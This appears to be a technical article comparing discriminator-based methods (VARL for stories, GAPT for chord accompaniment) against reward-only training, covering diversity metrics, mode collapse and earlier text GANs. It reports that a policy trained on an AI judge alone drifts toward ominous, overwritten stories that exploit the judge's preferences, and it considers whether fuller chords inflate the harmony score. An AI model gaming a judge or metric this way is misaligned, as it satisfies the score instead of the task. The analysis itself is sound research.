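The penalty shrinks as the policy approaches the human mix. Suppose the judge prefers an ominous story to its human rival 60% of the time, and any other story 40% of the time. A policy trained on the judge alone gets the most reward by writing only ominous stories. With an up-to-date discriminator and a gated reward, both kinds of story get the same average reward (0.21) when 13% of the policy's stories are ominous. The judge's preference still raises the share of ominous stories, but only from the human 10% to 13%.

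This protection is incomplete because the discriminator can only discourage the overuse of something it can recognise in a single output. It also has little information about variety within one prompt, because VARL's data contains only one human story for each. If the policy were always ominous on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest, its overall mix would match the human one, but a user who asked for the same story twenty times would get the same tone every time.

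A discriminator is also better at preventing collapse than at reversing it. GRPO compares the eight samples for a prompt with one another, so tone can affect the advantages only if the samples differ in tone. When half of the policy's stories are ominous, more than 99% of groups contain both ominous and non-ominous stories. That share falls to about a third when 95% of the stories are ominous, and to 8% when 99% are.

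### What each measure counts

**Entropy of annotated features.** An annotator labels each story on a feature such as tone, and the entropy of the labels is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of stories with label $v$. If a model used ten tones equally often, the entropy would be $\log 10$, or 2.30. If half of its stories were ominous and the other nine tones shared the rest equally, it would be 1.79, the same as for six equally common tones.

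The result depends on how finely the labels divide the stories. With only two labels, "ominous" and "other", the human mix of 10% and 90% has an entropy of 0.33, while the collapsed policy's even split has 0.69, so the collapsed policy would look more diverse than people. Entropy also rises with unwanted variety. One of the features in the VARL study is coherence, and a model that wrote equal numbers of coherent, mostly coherent, partially incoherent and incoherent stories would get the highest possible entropy on it.

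**Total variation distance from human features.** This measure compares the policy's shares $p(v)$ with the human shares $q(v)$:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|$$

Total variation distance is the smallest share of the policy's stories that would need a different label for their distribution to match that of the human stories. In the two-label example it is 0.4. It rises when the policy writes too many incoherent stories as well as when it writes too many menacing ones, which corrects the main weakness of entropy. But sampling noise keeps it above zero even when the underlying distributions are identical. If ten tones were equally common, two random samples of 200 human stories would be about 0.12 apart on average.

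Both measures lose information about how features combine when researchers calculate them for each feature separately and average the results. Suppose people write romances and horror stories equally often, and half of the stories in each genre end happily. A policy that gives every romance a happy ending and every horror story a sad one matches the entropy of human writing on both features and has a distance of zero from it, but writes only two of the four combinations of genre and ending.

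**The Vendi score.** This measure needs no labels. An encoder, a network that turns each output into a vector, provides the similarity between every pair of outputs. The similarities form an $N \times N$ matrix $K$ with ones on the diagonal. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ are the eigenvalues of $K/N$, which add up to 1, the score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Identical outputs score 1, and $N$ outputs with no similarity to each other score $N$. Two unrelated patterns used equally often score 2, and the score drops to 1.38 if one of them makes up 90% of the outputs. If the two patterns have a similarity of 0.6, equal use scores 1.65. (Wu and colleagues describe the score as the entropy itself, without the exponential, but their values of around 26 would then require about 200 billion sequences.)

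The Vendi score misses any difference that the encoder doesn't capture. It also measures how varied the outputs are, not how closely they resemble human ones, so a policy could match the human score with quite different chords, and random notes would score well.

### Why diversity needs a quality score beside it

Raising a language model's temperature makes its output more diverse. The temperature divides the model's scores for possible next tokens before the softmax turns them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more common, and a temperature near 0 makes the model choose the most likely token almost every time. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) shows the effect on a model trained on news. At a temperature of 2 its syntax breaks down, at 0.7 its sentences are both good and varied, and at 0 it repeats one sentence about a company's share price.

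The same experiments show that a quality score can be misleading without a measure of diversity. In one test, a fixed network generates the training data, and a sentence's quality score is based on the probability that network assigns to it. More probable sentences get lower scores, so lower is better.

| Model | Temperature | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| SeqGAN | Default | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN, a later text GAN | Default | 7.04 |
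| Likelihood training | 1.0 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood training | 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood training | 0.001 | 4.58 |

Likelihood training is ordinary next-token prediction on the data. A model trained this way looks worse than both GANs at the default temperature but far better at a low one. A model that only repeats a single sequence gets the best score.

Caccia and colleagues recommend a temperature sweep, which means sampling from each model at several temperatures and plotting quality against diversity. One model is better than another if its quality is higher at every level of diversity. A single point per model often can't show which is better, because one model may simply run at a lower effective temperature.

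### VARL's stories

VARL's Reddit stories come from WritingPrompts, a collection of writing prompts and the stories people wrote for them. Damani and colleagues kept 200 examples for testing. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the human stories and started every reinforcement learning run from that model.

The training judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, compared the policy's story with the human story for the same prompt and picked the better one. GPT-5.5 did the same for the final evaluation, with different instructions. GPT-5.5 also labelled 200 stories on 15 features, including genre, tone, tense, type of ending, pacing and amount of dialogue. A language model had proposed the features, and the researchers didn't adjust them.

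VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%, but GPT-5.5 still preferred the human story in nearly four out of five comparisons. Training on the judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate. If each test prompt was used for one comparison, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, so that difference could easily be chance.

The methods differed more clearly in the features of their stories. The policy trained on the judge alone had the lowest entropy, and its stories were the farthest from human ones. About 30% of them were overwritten, compared with almost none for the other methods. Training on the discriminator alone kept the stories close to human ones but raised the win rate only slightly. Fine-tuning alone lowered the win rate and made the stories' features less like human ones. The hero's heart swells with joy three times in the fine-tuned model's sample story.

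The training judge's instructions, which call for "imagery, tension, and narrative substance", may explain why the stories are ominous and overwritten. A policy can supply imagery by adding adjectives and tension by adding menace. GPT-5.5 was instructed not to reward description or drama for their own sake when it evaluated the stories, yet it preferred the judge-trained policy's stories about as often as VARL's. So the win rate alone would not have revealed the problem, even with a second judge and a more careful prompt.

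It is less clear how widely VARL's improvement extends. Its discriminator read descriptions covering tone, structure, verbosity, originality and coherence. At least five of the 15 evaluated features overlap with these, but others, such as tense and the amount of dialogue, have no heading in the descriptions. The published averages combine both groups, so they don't show whether the discriminator preserved variety only in the features that the descriptions cover. Comparing the two groups using the existing labels would answer this.

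If each of the 200 labelled stories came from a different test prompt, they also measure variety mainly across prompts and can't show whether the policy would write twenty different stories about the same lighthouse. No human readers compared the stories, and the published results don't show how much the findings vary across training seeds.

### GAPT's chords

GAPT provides stronger evidence, but for music. Its policy accompanies a live melody and must choose each chord before hearing the note played with it. Wu and colleagues first trained the policy by maximum likelihood on pairs of melodies and chords, then by reinforcement learning with PPO, a policy-gradient method that estimates its baseline with a second network. They measured harmony by how often the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity by the Vendi score.

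The main comparison removes the discriminator and changes nothing else. The researchers repeated it with GRPO in place of PPO. They also reproduced ReaLchords, an earlier system trained for harmony, with data from only one of their three training sets.

| System | Harmony, test set | Diversity, test set | Harmony, unseen dataset | Diversity, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
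| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| PPO without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| PPO with discriminator (GAPT) | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| GRPO without discriminator | 0.459 | 16.9 | 0.443 | 7.0 |
| GRPO with discriminator | 0.478 | 26.6 | 0.461 | 11.6 |
| Human chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

On the test set, the discriminator closed about 80% of the gap in diversity between the PPO policy and the human chords, and almost 90% of the gap for GRPO. A higher diversity score isn't always better, since on the unseen dataset the likelihood-trained model scored far above the human level but its chords fit the melody worst.

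The gain in diversity is unlikely to be due to chance. Over three training seeds, diversity averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.1. On the unseen dataset, the averages were 11.1 and 8.1, with standard deviations below 0.5. The gain in harmony is less certain, because it averaged 0.020 on the test set and the runs with the discriminator had a standard deviation of 0.017.

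Part of the harmony gain may also come from fuller chords, since a chord with more notes is more likely to contain the melody note by chance. The policy without the discriminator averaged 3.00 notes per chord, and GAPT averaged 3.18. If the melody note were picked at random from the twelve in an octave, that difference alone would add 0.015 to the harmony measure. Wu and colleagues consider the averages close enough to rule out systematic exploitation, which is reasonable because human chords have even more notes (3.28). It is still safer to conclude that the discriminator restored diversity without harming harmony than that it improved both.

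The diversity scores use an encoder from one of the models that supplied the task reward. This probably doesn't favour either policy, since both were trained on the same task reward, one with the discriminator and one without. Measuring diversity with an independent encoder would be a better test.

The next experiment replaced the fixed melodies with a second model that improvises a melody and reacts to the chords. GAPT scored 0.648 on harmony and 12.9 on diversity, compared with 0.540 and 5.7 without the discriminator. But likelihood training alone did at least as well on harmony (0.650) and much better on diversity (18.1). The researchers attribute this to the melody model having learned to adapt to the chords, so that the chord model rarely had to recover from a mistake.

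Twelve experienced musicians each played with three anonymous systems: the likelihood-trained model, ReaLchords and GAPT. The order varied between players. With each system they played a set melody, improvised with a change of key halfway through, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. They then rated three statements on a five-point scale.

GAPT had the highest average ratings for how well the harmony matched, how quickly the system adapted and how much control the player felt. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and control. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". In recordings of the sessions, GAPT's diversity was 11.8, compared with 9.8 for ReaLchords and 12.5 for the likelihood-trained model. GAPT also scored slightly higher than both on harmony.

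The musicians never played with the version of GAPT that lacks only the discriminator. ReaLchords also differs from GAPT in its training data and has no entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over possible next chords. The study therefore shows that musicians liked the whole system, and evidence of the discriminator's contribution has to come from the simulated comparisons.

### Mode collapse in GANs

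These results are surprising because GANs have a reputation for mode collapse. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) describes image generators that leave out some of the ten digits after training on all of them, and others that produce nearly identical pictures for the same caption.

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, attribute the loss of diversity in image generators to discriminators that judge each example separately. The generator follows the discriminator's gradient, which points in a similar direction for similar images. Nothing pushes the images apart, so they can all converge on whichever point the discriminator currently rates most realistic. The discriminator then learns to reject that point, but it gives every identical image the same gradient, so the whole cluster moves elsewhere without spreading out.

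A policy gradient shifts probability among the outputs the policy sampled, rather than moving outputs in this way. An overused kind of story therefore loses probability to the others in its group once the discriminator learns to score it lower. But the second half of the argument still applies when all the samples for a prompt are of the same kind, because their scores then provide no signal for changing the policy.

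One remedy is to let the discriminator compare outputs. Salimans and colleagues give the discriminator measurements of how close each image is to the others in its batch. Lin and colleagues join several samples from the same source into a pack, and the discriminator classifies the whole pack as real or generated.

Packing raises the penalty for missing styles more than the penalty for an uneven mix. Suppose people use a certain style 20% of the time and a policy never does. In a second case, people use two styles equally often, but the policy uses them 70% and 30% of the time. The best possible discriminator identifies the source of a single output correctly 60% of the time in either case. With packs of four, its accuracy rises to 80% in the first case and only 67% in the second. In a test with points from 25 clusters, packs of two were enough for the generator to cover all 25.

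VARL and GAPT don't use packing, and packing would be harder to use with language models. VARL's data has one human story per prompt, so a pack would have to mix prompts. Every story in a pack would also share one score, which would give the policy little information about which story was repetitive.

### Earlier text GANs

For text, Caccia and colleagues found that likelihood training beat every GAN they tested when they measured quality and diversity together. Their own GAN, based on SeqGAN, could combine improvements from several papers, including pretraining on the data and an entropy bonus. They also tuned it more heavily, trying 300 configurations on each dataset, compared with 50 for the likelihood-trained model.

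The best GANs changed least, with the smallest learning rates and considerable pretraining. Entropy fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began, and most published implementations tended towards extreme mode collapse.

On a news dataset, LeakGAN scored 0.27 on BLEU, a measure of quality, and 0.51 on Self-BLEU, which measures how much the generated sentences overlap with each other. Likelihood training at a temperature of 0.8 was better on both, with 0.32 and 0.41. The researchers point out that BLEU is a weak measure of quality, but likelihood training also scored better on measures that use a language model instead of overlapping phrases.

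ScratchGAN, a later system presented in *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019), narrowed the gap. It scored slightly better than likelihood training on one measure that combines quality and diversity, but on another measure the likelihood-trained samples appeared more diverse.

TextGAIL then did better by starting from pretrained networks. Its team, Wu and colleagues, is different from the Wu and colleagues who wrote GAPT. In a temperature sweep, TextGAIL achieved a better trade-off than ordinary fine-tuning on image captions and two prompted tasks, but not on news. One of the prompted tasks is to write a sentence from a few given words. The table shows the effect of removing parts of the method. Distinct-2 is the percentage of word pairs in the output that are distinct.

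| Training | Quality (BLEU-2) | Diversity (Distinct-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.74 | 8.66 |
| TextGAIL | 16.23 | 9.50 |
| Discriminator without pretraining | 15.14 | 9.14 |
| Discriminator that reads one text at a time | 13.72 | 8.40 |
| No human texts mixed into the policy's training | Diverged | Diverged |
| No PPO | Diverged | Diverged |

Pretraining alone wasn't enough, since SeqGAN training also diverged when it started from pretrained networks. The full TextGAIL discriminator scores a generated text and the human text for the same prompt relative to each other. When it scored one text at a time, as VARL's and GAPT's discriminators do, the model did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both measures. This is a reason for caution about VARL, although TextGAIL used a much smaller model and had no task reward.

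### What a task reward and other restraints change

The older studies compared text GANs with likelihood training, which keeps most of the data's variety, whereas the newer ones compare VARL and GAPT mainly with reinforcement learning on a task reward, which has already lost much of it. GAPT's results are consistent with both findings, because its diversity on the test set is between that of the likelihood-trained model it started from and that of the policy trained without a discriminator.

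A developer who needs only varied, human-like text may therefore do best with likelihood training and a well-chosen temperature. The discriminator is useful when likelihood training can't reach the required performance, as with GAPT's harmony or VARL's win rate. The task reward also gives the policy something to learn from when the discriminator's signal is poor, though in VARL a very low $D$ weakens the task reward's signal too.

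The other regularisers don't explain the gains in diversity. GAPT used an entropy bonus and a small KL penalty both with and without the discriminator. Without the discriminator, diversity still fell to about the level of ReaLchords, which had no entropy bonus. In VARL's story task, a KL penalty alone couldn't match the discriminator at any penalty strength tested. But neither study tried the discriminator without these terms on the tasks where it measured diversity, so the terms may still be necessary for stable training.

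Both studies support the claim that a discriminator restores diversity lost to a task reward. Only the music study repeated the result with different seeds, a second training algorithm, an unseen dataset and human users. For language models, the only evidence here for the claim is VARL's single story task, which used one base model and an AI judge. TextGAIL adds evidence that adversarial training can increase the diversity of text, but not that it can counteract the loss of diversity caused by a task reward.

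Neither VARL nor GAPT reports a temperature sweep, so sampling the plain policy at a higher temperature might recover some of the same variety. *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that temperature has little effect once preference training has collapsed a model, which would favour the discriminator. A developer could test this without new training by sampling twenty outputs for each of fifty prompts from both policies at several temperatures. Measuring quality and the variety within each prompt would show whether the discriminator offers more than a change in temperature.
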